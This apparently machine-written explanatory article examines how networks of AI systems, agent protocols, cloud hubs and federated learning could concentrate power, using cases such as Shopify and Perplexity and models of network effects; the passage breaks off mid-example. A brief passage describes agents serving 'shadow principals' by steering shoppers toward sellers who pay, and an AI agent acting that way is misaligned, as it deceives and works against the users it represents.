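# How networks of AI systems could concentrate power in a few hands

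## What is a networked AI system, and when do a few actors control it?

A networked AI system is a group of AI systems, or of people and organisations using AI, that share models, data, computing power or tasks. An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters, which its developer sets by training it on large amounts of data rather than by writing out rules. An AI agent is software that uses a model to plan and carry out tasks for someone, calling on other programs and services to do so. Few organisations can afford to train a large model or to own the machines that run one, so most rent both the model and the machines. They usually rent the machines through cloud computing, in which a company owns data centres, which are buildings full of processors, and charges customers to use them over the internet.

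These links give a small business technology it could not build itself. They also put other companies, and sometimes governments, between the business and the people it deals with. How the links work determines whether control is spread widely or held by a few actors.

### A shop and the companies behind it

Kyoto Botanicals is a small online shop that sells products including supplements with CBD, a compound from the cannabis plant. It runs on Shopify, a Canadian company that supplies shops with storefront software and payment processing. Shopify also passes product data to AI agents such as ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, through a service called Agentic Storefronts. Observer's *Shopify CEO Tobi Lütke’s $3.7 Billion Quarter Tests His A.I. Shopping Strategy* (2026) reports that only about 20 per cent of the shop's products qualify for that service, because Shopify's catalogue restricts CBD supplements.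 This could reduce the shop's sales, since 14.3 per cent of visitors from ChatGPT bought something between 1 and 24 October 2026, against 3.22 per cent of visitors from ordinary search results. The founder, Mark Gillilan, declined to give visitor or order counts, so the gap may rest on very few sales. He told Observer that Shopify's merchants "are ultimately at their mercy", but also that shoppers still find his product pages through chatbots.

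Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, built much of its business on Amazon's cloud and used an Amazon service to reach models from the developer Anthropic (Ford and Day, 2026, *Microsoft signs $750 million Azure cloud deal with AI firm Perplexity*). A single search could involve Perplexity's application, Anthropic's model and Amazon's machines. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity to stop its AI tools from buying goods on Amazon's marketplace. The suit did not concern the cloud contract, and Perplexity went on renting Amazon's machines, but it was now in court against a company whose servers it needed every day.

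### Five kinds of link

Many applications can run on one model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, found that nearly all of them rely on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. A model's developer could become the central operator, meaning the body that runs a system others cannot avoid. It can change the price, the terms of use or the model's behaviour for every application at once. A fault in the model can also affect all of these applications, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists homogeneity and correlated failures among the dangers of networks of agents.

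Agents can also deal with one another, or with shops and databases, through an agent protocol, a shared technical standard for such exchanges. OpenAI describes one of these, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, as infrastructure connecting users to merchants, according to Digiday's *Shopify says purchases are coming ‘inside ChatGPT’ through agentic storefronts*. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) distinguishes a platform, which ranks and matches buyers and sellers, from a protocol, which can fix in advance who gets access and how payments settle. Whoever writes the standard could therefore have control, and so could the company whose platform most people use to reach the agents, even if the standard is open.

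In federated learning, organisations train a model jointly without pooling their data. Suppose several hospitals want a model that reads scans. Each trains a copy on its own patients' records and sends only the changes in the model's parameters to a coordinating server. The server averages the changes and sends back an updated model, and the process repeats. The records never leave the hospitals, but whoever runs the server may decide which hospitals take part and who can use the finished model.

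AI systems can be linked through shared computing power, a connection most users never see. The central operator is likely to be a hyperscaler, one of the few companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that own very large fleets of data centres. Universities or smaller firms can instead pool their own machines, and the body that allocates computing time then holds a comparable position.

Finally, governments can connect their databases so that an AI system can search tax, health, police and benefit records together. The central operator might be a ministry, or a contractor that built the connecting software and is the only one that knows how to maintain it. Citizens cannot move their tax records to another state the way a shop can, in principle, switch suppliers.

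### Federation and hub

Any of these links can form a federation or run through a hub. In a federation, the members stay independent and work together under common rules. A hub is a system that others must pass through to reach one another or a resource they need. The two differ in what the remaining participants can still do when one is removed. If ten organisations each connect directly to all the others, they have 45 connections between them, and if one drops out the remaining nine carry on. If the ten connect only through an eleventh, they need just ten connections, which are cheaper to build and maintain, but no member can reach any other if the eleventh shuts down or refuses service.

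A system's name doesn't reliably show whether it has a central point of control. Federated learning with a single coordinating server has a hub, at least for the training itself. When government databases are joined, agencies may keep their own records and answer each request under agreed rules, or they may copy everything into one store that a single office controls. The agencies are connected in both designs, but in the second they must go through that office to reach what used to be their own files.

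### Share, dependence, power and lock-in

Market share, dependence, power over other people's decisions, and lock-in are different things, and a company can have one without the others, as the Shopify case shows. People often conflate them when arguing about control over AI.

Market share is a company's portion of the sales or usage in a market. Shopping through agents accounts for very little by this measure so far. Shopify's president said in November 2026 that the volume was still small. According to BetaKit's *Shopify posts $462-million USD net income*, the president also said that the preceding quarter was the first in which the company saw shoppers experimenting with handing purchases over to personal agents. Yet Shopify was already deciding which products its agent channel would carry.

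A member's dependence on a link is what it would lose if the link disappeared and it switched to the best available substitute. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, treat the AI industry as a network in which one organisation is upstream of another if it supplies inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. An upstream organisation's choices affect its direct customers, their customers, and so on down to the end user. They write that "Dependencies create power". Starting from 36 model developers, they searched public documents from November 2022 onwards and used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 of them. The resulting map covers about 9,700 organisations. They acknowledge that it omits private deals, and its coverage is densest around the large developers. The map also doesn't show how much one organisation depends on another.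 It shows that Amazon supplies Perplexity, for example, but not whether Perplexity could replace Amazon in a week or not at all.

Power over decisions is a separate matter. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt the sociologist Max Weber's definition: an actor has power if it can secure the outcomes it prefers even when others resist. Shopify's rule on CBD is an example, since Gillilan would presumably like to list the other 80 per cent of his products. An actor can also use power without those affected seeing it. In Modern Retail's *2026 will prove whether AI checkout is here to stay* (2026), a co-founder of Winx Health, which sells sexual health products, called AI shopping engines "kind of a black box" because she found it very hard to track how often her products appeared. A seller in that position does not know whether anyone has made a decision that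 she might want to resist.

Lock-in is a state that members could in principle leave or change, but only at great cost. The switching cost is the money, time, data or functions a customer would lose by moving to another provider. Staying with a provider is not enough to show lock-in, because satisfied customers stay too. Gillilan told Observer that he "won't be going anywhere soon" and gave Shopify's security as one reason. Another merchant, the wedding-ring seller Damien Castagnozzi, had moved his store to Shopify from a competitor in April 2026, so at least one small shop found the switching cost bearable. His move is weak evidence of how hard switching would be for a large retailer with years of order history and custom software.

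Power is concentrated, in the sense used here, when a few actors can decide matters for many others who have little means to refuse or remove them. Market share is at most a hint of this. A company with most of a market may have little power over its customers if they can leave overnight, and a supplier with a tiny share may have a great deal of power over the few buyers who cannot do without it. Dependence and lock-in are more relevant than market share because they take away the means to refuse.

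### How far "extreme" concentration goes beyond monopoly

Some researchers worry about an outcome much worse than a dominant supplier. Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration by three conditions, all of which must hold:

- AI enables a single actor or a small group to acquire power, whether economic, political, military or over what people know and believe.
- The actor uses that power to severely disempower a majority of people.
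- The disempowerment becomes structurally entrenched, in a self-reinforcing order that "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

An ordinary monopoly meets none of these in full. Stead and Hobbs count economic monopolies among the familiar forms of concentrated power. A monopoly can overcharge its customers and keep competitors out, but its power usually doesn't extend beyond its market, and courts or legislatures can break it up. As a baseline, *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that no country today earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1 per cent.

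The two ideas overlap on technological dependency, which Stead and Hobbs include among the ways power could become entrenched. This is lock-in on the scale of a whole society, which comes to rely on AI systems because they have become essential or because the alternatives have disappeared. But a developer could make an entire industry dependent on its model and still fall far short of the definition, so long as the people in that industry could still vote, go to court and earn a living some other way.

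### What the standard index measures

Competition authorities have a standard number for concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Take each firm's market share in per cent, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, the maximum. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the index rises when a big firm takes customers from a small one. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, about 3.3 in this example. United States agencies treat a market as highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

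*Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a single-author working paper, applies the index to each layer of the AI industry. Usage of leading models scores about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410, both below the American threshold. Scores are much higher further upstream, at 8,100 for the advanced packaging that joins the parts of an AI chip and 10,000 for the machines that print the most advanced circuits, which a single company makes. Someone who looked only at the market for models would miss this concentration and conclude that nobody dominates AI.

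The index does not account for links between markets. Suppose ten applications each hold 10 per cent of their market. Each contributes 10² = 100, so the index is 1,000, which indicates healthy competition. If all ten run on one company's model, the score for applications is still 1,000, although that company could alter or shut down all of them. Measuring the model layer separately, as Akimitsu's method would, gives a score of 10,000 for the models these applications use. However, that score would overstate the developer's power if the ten could switch to an equally good model over a weekend.

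Even within one market, a few firms can dominate while the concentration score stays moderate. Stead and Hobbs say Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. If three firms split two-thirds of a market equally and many tiny firms shared the rest, the score would be only about 1,500. Conversely, Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that high concentration doesn't reliably indicate market power, because a firm may have grown large simply by being better.

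Measuring power itself would require more than shares, and no single number for it is available yet. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a composite score for the power of different actors over AI, but it covers only the theoretical framework, the first of the ten steps that an international handbook recommends for building such indices.

### Refusing, leaving, replacing

For each link, one can ask separately whether its members can refuse the operator's terms, leave, or replace the operator. The answers often differ for the same link. In March 2026, Shopify announced that it would open the ChatGPT channel for its merchants by default. Merchants could decline by changing their settings, but no setting would admit a product that the catalogue's rules exclude.

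Perplexity's position is similarly mixed. In January 2026 it agreed to spend $750 million over three years on Microsoft's cloud, while saying that Amazon remained its preferred cloud provider. Microsoft confirmed that its Foundry service would be Perplexity's primary platform for AI models, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity signs $750 million deal with Microsoft*. Using competing providers at once is called multi-homing, and it makes a threat from either provider less serious. The contract gave Perplexity a second route to Anthropic's models, which doesn't help if the problem is with Anthropic. But Foundry also carries models from OpenAI and xAI, and Microsoft's chief executive said that more than 1,500 of its customers had already used both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

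Replacement can go further when users run the model on their own computers. In September 2026 Perplexity introduced an agent that splits its work between cloud models and smaller open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *Your files stay put* (Nuñez, 2026) describes how the agent can begin a task in the cloud and hand the confidential portions to a model on the user's computer without starting again. The user does not need a cloud operator for those portions, but the rest of the task still goes to large models in the data centre, and the user's computer must be a recent Apple Mac.

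## Does connecting systems spread power or create a central operator?

Connecting systems can spread power or create a central operator, depending on what users can still reach without that operator. If a connection lets customers of a small service reach everyone on a large one, they have less reason to move to the large one. If the only connection runs through one company's system, that company gains power over everyone who uses it. Economists have models of both situations, most of them decades older than AI agents.

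### Why a large network may refuse to connect

Many products become more useful to each user as more people use them, which economists call a network effect. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, describe three sources of it. A telephone can reach more people when more people have one, programmers write more software for popular kinds of computer, and more mechanics know how to repair common makes of car. The size of the effect depends on how many people use compatible products, which may be far more than one company's customers. For example, record players of every brand play the same records, so the owner of an unpopular brand has just as many records to choose from.

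Suppose two messaging services have 60 and 40 users, and each user's benefit is 0.1 times the number of users they can reach (counting themselves, for simplicity). While the services are separate, each user of the larger one gets a benefit of 6 and each user of the smaller one gets 4. Once they connect, everyone can reach 100 people and gets 10, so the total benefit rises from 520 to 1,000. But the larger service, which could previously charge each user up to 2 more than its rival without being the worse deal, can no longer charge any more than its rival without becoming the worse deal.

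In Katz and Shapiro's model, a customer will pay r + v(y) for a service, where r is what the service would be worth to that customer if nobody else used it, and v(y) is the extra value of a network with y users. Each new user adds value, but less than the one before. (The example above assumes every user adds the same value, to keep the arithmetic easy.) Customers first guess how large each network will be. The firms then decide how many customers to serve, and prices adjust until no customer would rather buy from a different firm. Katz and Shapiro accept only outcomes in which the guesses are correct.

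If all the services are compatible, there is only one equilibrium, and the firms end up the same size. If they are incompatible, there can be several equilibria. In some of these, one firm has the whole market only because customers expected it to, since few people want to join a network they think will stay small. Total sales are highest when all the services are compatible. Even so, firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when society would gain from it. Small firms tend to favour it, sometimes even when it would leave society worse off.

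The model covers a single period and assumes that all customers value the network equally, and Katz and Shapiro declined to draw policy conclusions from it. They also noted that a firm that cannot profit from the size of its network may never invest in building one. The model's assumption of correct guesses may not hold for AI agents. In *How AI Agents Follow the Herd of AI?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), agents played a game with network effects. Without past data, they failed to work out the equilibrium. When the network effects were strong, they kept overestimating how many others would take part, despite evidence to the contrary. If agents choose services on people's behalf, such errors could affect which network wins.

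How firms connect also matters. A common standard requires every firm's agreement, so the largest can refuse, but a single firm can build an adapter without asking anyone. In the 1960s, Honeywell wrote a program that let its mainframe computers run software written for IBM's. Katz and Shapiro note that a firm that would lose from an adapter may spend money to block it, perhaps in court. In their model, blocking isn't always bad for society, because a small firm may build an adapter that costs more than it benefits users, mainly to take customers from a large firm.

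### The case of internet backbones

Backbones are the long-distance networks that carry traffic between internet service providers. According to *The Digital Handshake*, no industry-specific rules governed how backbones connected to one another, so their owners negotiated the terms. In 1998 WorldCom and MCI, which each owned one of the four largest backbones, wanted to merge. American and European authorities feared that the merged company would let its connections with competitors deteriorate, so they made the two companies give up about half of their internet assets before merging.

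*Connectivity in the Commercial Internet* (Crémer, Rey and Tirole, 1999) extended Katz and Shapiro's model to this case. Crémer, Rey and Tirole had advised GTE, which owned a competing backbone, on the merger. In their model, each backbone has some existing customers under contract and competes for new ones. The quality of the connection, θ, runs from 0 (no connection) to 1 (a perfect one). A customer's benefit depends on the size of their own network plus θ times the size of the other. In the example with 60 and 40 users, a connection of quality 0.5 would give benefits of 8 and 7, so the larger service would keep half of its lead. The connection is only as good as its worse end, so the company that wants lower quality decides for both.

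A poor connection makes both services less useful, so fewer new customers sign up. But the smaller service suffers more, so the larger one wins a bigger share of those who do. Putting example numbers into Crémer and colleagues' equations shows how these effects balance for the larger company. Suppose there are 100 existing customers, split 60–40, and 100 potential new ones. The strength of the network effect is 0.4, where the model allows anything below 0.5, and each new customer costs a company 0.6 to connect to its service, on a scale where the keenest would pay 1 for the service alone. With a perfect connection between the companies, each signs up 44 new customers. With no connection, the larger company signs up 47 and the smaller one 7. The total falls by more than a third, yet the larger company's profit on new customers rises by about 13 per cent. If the existing customers are split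 55–45 instead, the larger company would sign up only 37 new customers without a connection, so it prefers to connect.

The incentive to degrade a connection therefore depends heavily on differences in size. Crémer and colleagues found that with four equal backbones, none gains by degrading a connection. If two merge, the new company still has no reason to degrade its links to both remaining rivals at once, but it may gain by degrading its link to just one. They also found that a dominant company can have a stronger incentive to degrade a connection when some existing customers already use both networks, because those customers can still reach everyone and the company loses less demand. This practice, called multi-homing, protects the customers who do it but may leave everyone else more exposed.

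Malueg and Schwartz (2006), in *Compatibility Incentives of a Large Network Facing Multiple Rivals*, reached a less worrying conclusion. In their model, the largest network faces several rivals that stay compatible with one another. Because those rivals also compete among themselves, new customers expect their shared network to grow quickly, and the market can tip away from the largest firm whatever its share. Refusing to connect can be profitable only if the largest firm has more than half of the existing customers. On this reasoning, an AI company with 30 per cent of its market would gain little by cutting itself off, as long as its competitors' systems work together.

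### How a connection can itself create a hub

The networks in these models connect directly to each other. Organisations often connect through a third party's hub instead, because this takes far fewer links. How much of the value from connecting can the hub's operator keep?

Game theorists often use the Shapley value to divide joint gains. Each participant's share is the value it adds when it joins those already in the group, averaged over every order in which the participants could join one at a time.

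Suppose there are n members. Each creates one unit of value if it can use the hub and no value if it cannot. The hub creates no value without members.

- A member's arrival adds 1 if the hub is already there and 0 if it is not. The hub comes before any given member in half of the orders, so each member's share is 1/2.
- The hub's arrival adds one unit for every member already waiting. On average half of the members are waiting, so the operator's share is n/2.
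- The shares add up to the total: n × 1/2 + n/2 = n.

With ten members, the operator gets 5 units and each member gets half a unit. If there were a second, identical hub, members could use either.

- A member's arrival adds nothing only if the member comes before both hubs. Each of the three is equally likely to come first, so this happens in one third of the orders, and the member's share is 2/3.
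- A hub's arrival adds a given member's unit only if the member is already there and the other hub is not. The order must be member, this hub, other hub, which is one of six possibilities. Each operator therefore gets 1/6 per member, or n/6 in total.
- Again the shares add up: 2n/3 + n/6 + n/6 = n.

The second hub produces nothing that the first could not, but it raises each member's share from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same reasoning, each member's share with k hubs is k/(k + 1), or about 91 per cent with ten. If two hubs merge into one, each member's share falls back to 1/2, although the technology hasn't changed.

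A partial substitute for the hub also helps a member. If the member could create 0.8 units without any hub, only the remaining 0.2 would depend on the operator. The operator would get half of that, and the member would keep 0.9. A hub could therefore handle all of the member's transactions and still have little power over the member.

The calculation changes somewhat if the members want to reach one another. If each pair of members creates one unit, ten members create 45. When a pair needs the hub, all three parties are necessary and each gets a third of the unit. The operator collects 15 units and each member, who belongs to nine pairs, collects 3. With direct links, the two members of a pair would split their unit, and each member would collect 4.5. Each member therefore gets 1.5 units less by using the hub, which is worthwhile only if direct links would cost each member more than that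 to build and run.

These figures rest on the strong assumptions that everyone knows what the connection is worth, hubs cost nothing to run and have room for everybody, members can change hubs freely, and operators do not collude. The Shapley value also assumes a kind of even-handed bargaining. The operator of a single hub might take nearly the whole unit if it could set a price and refuse to negotiate, while two operators that kept undercutting each other might end up with almost nothing. The exact shares are not predictions, but members do better with an alternative under any of these rules.

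### Why hubs last

Switching costs can make a second hub almost useless. Suppose a member gains 1 from using hub A and would lose s of that by moving to hub B. The member adds 1 if A is already there when it arrives, as happens in half of the possible arrival orders, and 1 − s if only B is there, as happens in one order in six. Its share is therefore 1/2 + (1 − s)/6. If switching is free, this is 2/3, as before. If switching would wipe out the whole gain (s = 1), it is 1/2, the same as if B did not exist. At s = 0.5, the operator of A gets a third of the gain, twice what it would get with free switching.

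High switching costs don't necessarily leave customers worse off overall, because suppliers who expect to keep customers for years may offer large discounts to win them. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) cites research that associates lower switching costs with more customer turnover and stronger competition on platforms. It also cites a study by Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi as a challenge to the idea that this always holds.

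Customers who would all gain by leaving together may still stay. Crémer and colleagues considered whether internet service providers could avoid an expensive backbone by combining connections of their own. The providers would have to agree on who pays for new capacity and who is responsible for delays. Some had long contracts, and some would have had to change their internet addresses. The backbone's operator could also break up the group by offering a few of them a better price. Crémer and colleagues did not try to measure these obstacles, but a group of small firms trying to leave a shared AI platform would face each of them too.

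Newcomers can also strengthen a hub by linking to whatever already has many links, a tendency network scientists call preferential attachment. In *Fueling Concentration*, Agranat and Gal (2025) expect this to happen with AI agents, as buyers tend to choose the agents that other buyers already use. They predict that a few agents will become hubs and that the others may have to leave the market.

Whether the largest hub becomes a monopoly depends on how strongly newcomers favour larger hubs. Suppose three hubs have 6, 3 and 1 users, and a newcomer's chance of joining each is proportional to its size, so 60, 30 and 10 per cent. After 100 newcomers, the hubs will have 66, 33 and 11 users on average. The leader is much further ahead in numbers, but its expected share is still 60 per cent. This pattern, called simple preferential attachment, can preserve an early lead without producing a monopoly.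 If the chance is instead proportional to the square of each hub's size, the leader attracts 78 per cent of newcomers at the start and its expected share keeps growing. Agranat and Gal do not measure which pattern AI agents follow.

Dominant platforms also sometimes fall when a new platform wins over their best-connected participants, and Agranat (2024) gives examples of industries where this happened. A popular seller or performer who moves can give many other users a reason to follow. Agranat's later dissertation, *Hub-Plucking, Hub-Contestability, and Hub Power*, lists what determines the power of such participants: how attractive they are to others, how much the platform depends on them, how feasible it is for them to switch, and whether anyone has countervailing power. An AI platform that relies on a few large retailers would be vulnerable in this way, and one with millions of small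 shops less so, since no single shop could take many customers with it.

### What happened to networks that began as federations

The internet is a federation in the sense that independent networks exchange traffic under common rules. Those rules let thousands of providers take part, but they did not keep the long-distance layer from becoming concentrated by the late 1990s. Crémer and colleagues counted about 7,000 internet service providers, 4,500 of them in the United States. The European Commission identified 16 firms in the top tier above these providers, with combined revenue of $2.3 billion in 1997. It put WorldCom's share of that revenue at 35 to 45 per cent and MCI's at 5 to 15 per cent. There were good technical reasons for some of this concentration, because a hierarchy makes it simpler to route traffic and reduces the number of agreements each network must negotiate.

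Email is similarly open, since anyone can set up a mail server and send messages to any other server. But large email providers filter incoming mail for spam, and a small server whose messages they reject cannot reach their users. Leaving a provider can also be hard. Unless users have bought their own domain name, their address usually belongs to the provider, so when they switch they have to give every contact, bank and employer a new one.

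Mastodon is a social network of independently run servers, whose users can follow people on other servers through an open standard called ActivityPub. Raman and colleagues found in a 2019 measurement study that a small minority of servers held most of the users and that many servers depended on the same few hosting companies. The study predates the wave of users who joined from Twitter in 2022, so it doesn't show how concentrated Mastodon is today. A large server also doesn't control its users the way a conventional social network can, because they can move to another server and keep their followers, though not their old posts. Its main power is over other servers. If the administrators of the largest servers block a small one, the small server's users lose contact with much of the network.

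Anyone can publish a page on the web, and anyone with the address can open it. But most readers need help finding it, and a few search engines provide most of that help. A shop that disappears from search results may lose much of its trade, even though its site is still online. Chatbots that recommend products are starting to play a similar role.

Nottingham argues in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (RFC 9518) that standards bodies have limited ability to prevent many forms of centralisation, although they can still help to decentralise the internet. The document is informational, not a standard, and the editor of the RFC series published it as an independent contribution. Nottingham (2023) writes in *What Can Internet Standards Do About Centralisation?* that it went through more than two years of review and revision. The cases above support his caution. A standard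 can specify how two mail servers exchange a message, but it can't make people spread themselves across servers, and it usually can't force a server's owner to accept the message. Laws can go further. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, for example, obliges large messaging services to work with smaller ones.

The same limit applies to the protocols that connect AI agents. Two of the best known come from single companies: Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data. Both are open source, but Marro and Torr still see a risk of fragmentation or lock-in. They do note Google's announcement that the Linux Foundation, a non-profit, will look after its protocol. Moving a protocol to a neutral body prevents one company from rewriting the rules, but most users could still choose the same company's agent.

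### Do AI agents bypass hubs or become them?

Marro and Torr expect agents to weaken the hold of existing platforms. Companies often leave their systems unconnected because programmers need weeks to build and maintain each link. An agent can read the descriptions of two systems, work out which data fields correspond, and write the code that translates between them. If a company offers no technical access, an agent can use its website as a person would, by clicking buttons and filling in forms. On WebArena, a test of such web tasks, the best reported score rose from 8.87 per cent in March 2023 to 71.6 per cent in January 2026, close to the human score of 78.24 per cent. In Katz and Shapiro's terms, an agent is an adapter that almost anyone can build, so the larger firm cannot block a connection simply by refusing to agree to it.

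A platform can still try to block an agent that acts as an adapter, as Katz and Shapiro anticipated. Amazon's lawsuit over Perplexity's shopping tools is one attempt. Marro and Torr themselves describe another defence, a tool from the internet company Cloudflare that leads suspected AI crawlers through decoy pages full of nonsense. If platforms can reliably detect agents, they can limit agents' access, much as the less willing of two internet backbones sets the quality of the connection between them.

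An agent could copy a user's posts and contact list from one social network to another, but the user's friends would still be on the first. The agent could also check both networks and post to both, which would make multi-homing (using several networks at once) much easier. Agents therefore seem more likely to lower switching costs than to remove network effects, at least while platforms can block messages between them.

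Agranat and Gal think that agents will create a new network effect. They base this on bargaining power rather than data, which they think new companies can obtain more easily than people often assume. When many shoppers let one agent buy for them, it can threaten to take all their business elsewhere. Sellers then offer it better terms, which attract more shoppers and strengthen the threat. Agranat and Gal imagine an agent that represents 25 per cent of the buyers at the retailer Target. Target might give in even though that share is well below the level at which competition law usually treats a company as dominant. The agent could also combine smaller shares of different markets, such as 20 per cent of flashlight buyers and 15 per cent of tomato buyers, when it bargains with a shop that sells both.

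Their examples are invented, and the first step needs more support. In the simple hub model above, the ten members get half of the ten units whether they bargain with the hub separately or as one, so pooling gains them nothing. Pooling helps only if losing many customers at once costs the seller more per customer than losing one. That is plausible for a shop that can easily replace a single buyer but not a quarter of its trade, and less so for a seller with a long waiting list.

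Even if sellers make concessions, shoppers may not receive the benefit. Agranat and Gal accept that pooled buying could offset the power of dominant sellers, but they worry that the companies behind the agents will keep the gains. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, similarly argue that an agent may serve the aims of developers, platforms or advertisers, which they call shadow principals, alongside its user's. An agent that steered shoppers towards sellers who paid for it would have less to offer new users, so the growth that Agranat and Gal describe might slow.

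The two positions are largely compatible. Marro and Torr, citing Agranat and Gal, concede that lock-in may move from platforms to agents. A shopper whose agent compares every store no longer depends on one marketplace, but may now depend on the agent. Three conditions will probably determine which effect is larger.

The outcome depends first on whether websites can shut agents out, and especially whether they can do so selectively. If the law and the technology let every agent in, small agents can offer much the same access as large ones. If websites can exclude all agents, existing platforms keep their position. Power could become most concentrated if big platforms sign agreements with a few large agents and block the rest. New agents then couldn't act as adapters, and shoppers would have to use one of the few with a deal.

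Users may also be reluctant to change agents. An agent that has handled someone's shopping for three years has a record of their sizes, allergies and payment details, and the user may not want to provide all of this again. But agents are good at translating between systems, and in principle a new agent could get this information from the old one or from the user's account. Marro and Torr's argument would then apply to agents as well as to websites. The company that runs the old agent would have the same reasons to obstruct this transfer as a marketplace has now. Users would also have less real choice among agents if the agents ran on the same few developers' models, as nearly all of those in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* do.

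Finally, the outcome depends heavily on how much an agent improves as it grows. A larger agent might get better prices or earn more trust. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect network effects to come from trusted outcomes as AI output becomes cheap, which would favour agents with a long record of reliable work. But Pinar Yildirim, an economist at the Wharton School, argues in PYMNTS's *AI May Redefine What Makes Platforms Competitive* that AI strengthens some network effects and replaces others, which weakens the link between a platform's number of users and its market power.

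There is little evidence yet on any of this. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to make it easier to search, communicate and agree contracts, but also to cause congestion and obscure prices. They treat the net effect on welfare as an empirical question. Researchers could test Agranat and Gal's central claim fairly easily by having agents with very different numbers of users ask the same sellers for the same goods, and seeing whether the agents with more users get better terms.

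## How does data end up with the central operator?

A central operator can gain data even when nobody intends to give it any. People who use a chatbot every day leave a long record of their questions with the company that runs it. A government that links its databases may let one office search records that several agencies collected separately. Some networks try to avoid this by leaving the records with their members. Federated learning is the best-known such design, but the operator can still have a lot of control without holding the data.

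### Training a model without pooling the records

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed federated learning at Google as a way to learn from what people type and photograph on their phones without copying it to a data centre. Their method, federated averaging, repeats four steps:

1. The server chooses some of the members and sends them the current model.
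2. Each of these members trains its copy on its own records, often going through them several times.
3. Each member sends its new parameters back to the server.
4. The server averages the parameters, weighting each member by its number of records, and uses the result to start the next round.

Suppose three hospitals have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 patient records, and after a round of training they return 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 for the same parameter. The server calculates:

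(6,000 × 0.2 + 3,000 × 0.5 + 1,000 × 0.9) / 10,000 = 3,600 / 10,000 = 0.36

It does the same for every other parameter, and there may be millions of them.

Averaging models can easily go wrong. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two small models trained from different random starting points, the result was bad, but when both models started from the same point, the average did better than either. Every member therefore needs to begin a round with the same model, which is one reason to have a server. Letting members train more between exchanges cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

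### What the server's operator still decides

The server's operator may choose how to combine the hospitals' results. Weighting by number of records gives the largest hospital 60 per cent of the influence. The parameter would be 0.53 if the operator counted all three hospitals equally, and 0.30 if it left out the smallest. No rule is right in every case. The smallest hospital's result might be unusual because it has few patients, or because it treats a group that the others rarely see. In the second case, giving its result little weight could make the model worse for that group.

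Google's phone networks leave many other decisions to the centre. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual process. The server selects participants from the eligible phones and sends them the model and a training program. An engineer decides when to stop training, and the application's owner decides how to release the result. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged from the start that members must place "some trust" in the server.

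Hospitals can negotiate these points in a contract, which phone owners can't. But *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026), which is mainly about creative work, argues that federated learning typically spreads out the computation while the operator keeps ownership of the model. Even if the hospitals vote on everything, their patients may have no say. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) points out that when institutions train a model together, they use it to make decisions about their customers, who don't belong to the group.

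### What the updates reveal

A member's update is calculated from its data, so it can reveal some of that data. Many neural networks contain units that multiply each input by a weight and add a constant, called the bias. When such a unit learns from a single record, the calculated change to a weight is some factor times the input, and the change to the bias is the factor alone. If a patient's age is 70 and the factor is 0.5, a member hospital sends 35 and 0.5. Anyone who sees both numbers can divide 35 by 0.5 to get 70. With several records, the division gives only a weighted average of them.

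In *No More Guessing*, Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a way for a dishonest server to separate the records again. The server's operator chooses the model's parameters so that different units respond to different groups of records, then adjusts them over several rounds until a group contains only one record, which an algebraic test confirms. In experiments on tabular data, the attack recovered exact records even from large batches. It requires members to load the parameters they receive without checking them. It also assumes that they send an update after a single training step on all their data, so it does not directly cover federated averaging, in which members train locally for longer.

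The risk seems lower if the operator follows the rules and only studies the updates it receives. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct images from updates under these conditions. They failed with most modern image models in their usual configurations, even when the update came from one image. They recovered part of an image from one model, Swin-T, but the reconstruction was almost entirely noise once the batch held a second image. They tested each configuration on a single target, and they warn that common medical-imaging models resemble the ones they could attack. Five of the paper's seven authors work at Scaleout Systems, which makes federated learning software.

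Uncertainty about leakage has already affected at least one project. Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the updates might allow one participant to reconstruct another's private information, and the providers did not extend the pilot. Neither experiment shows whether the regulator was too cautious, because the pilot used tables of patient data, whereas Valadi and colleagues studied images, and Diana and colleagues assumed a malicious server. According to Valadi and colleagues, Swedish authorities have since become more open to federated learning, provided that projects assess the specific risks.

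### Hiding the updates or removing the server

Secure aggregation lets a server calculate the total without seeing any member's contribution. In the example, the hospitals' weighted contributions are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.09, which add up to 0.36. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds and the other subtracts. Suppose the first and second hospitals choose 5, the first and third choose 2, and the second and third choose 7:

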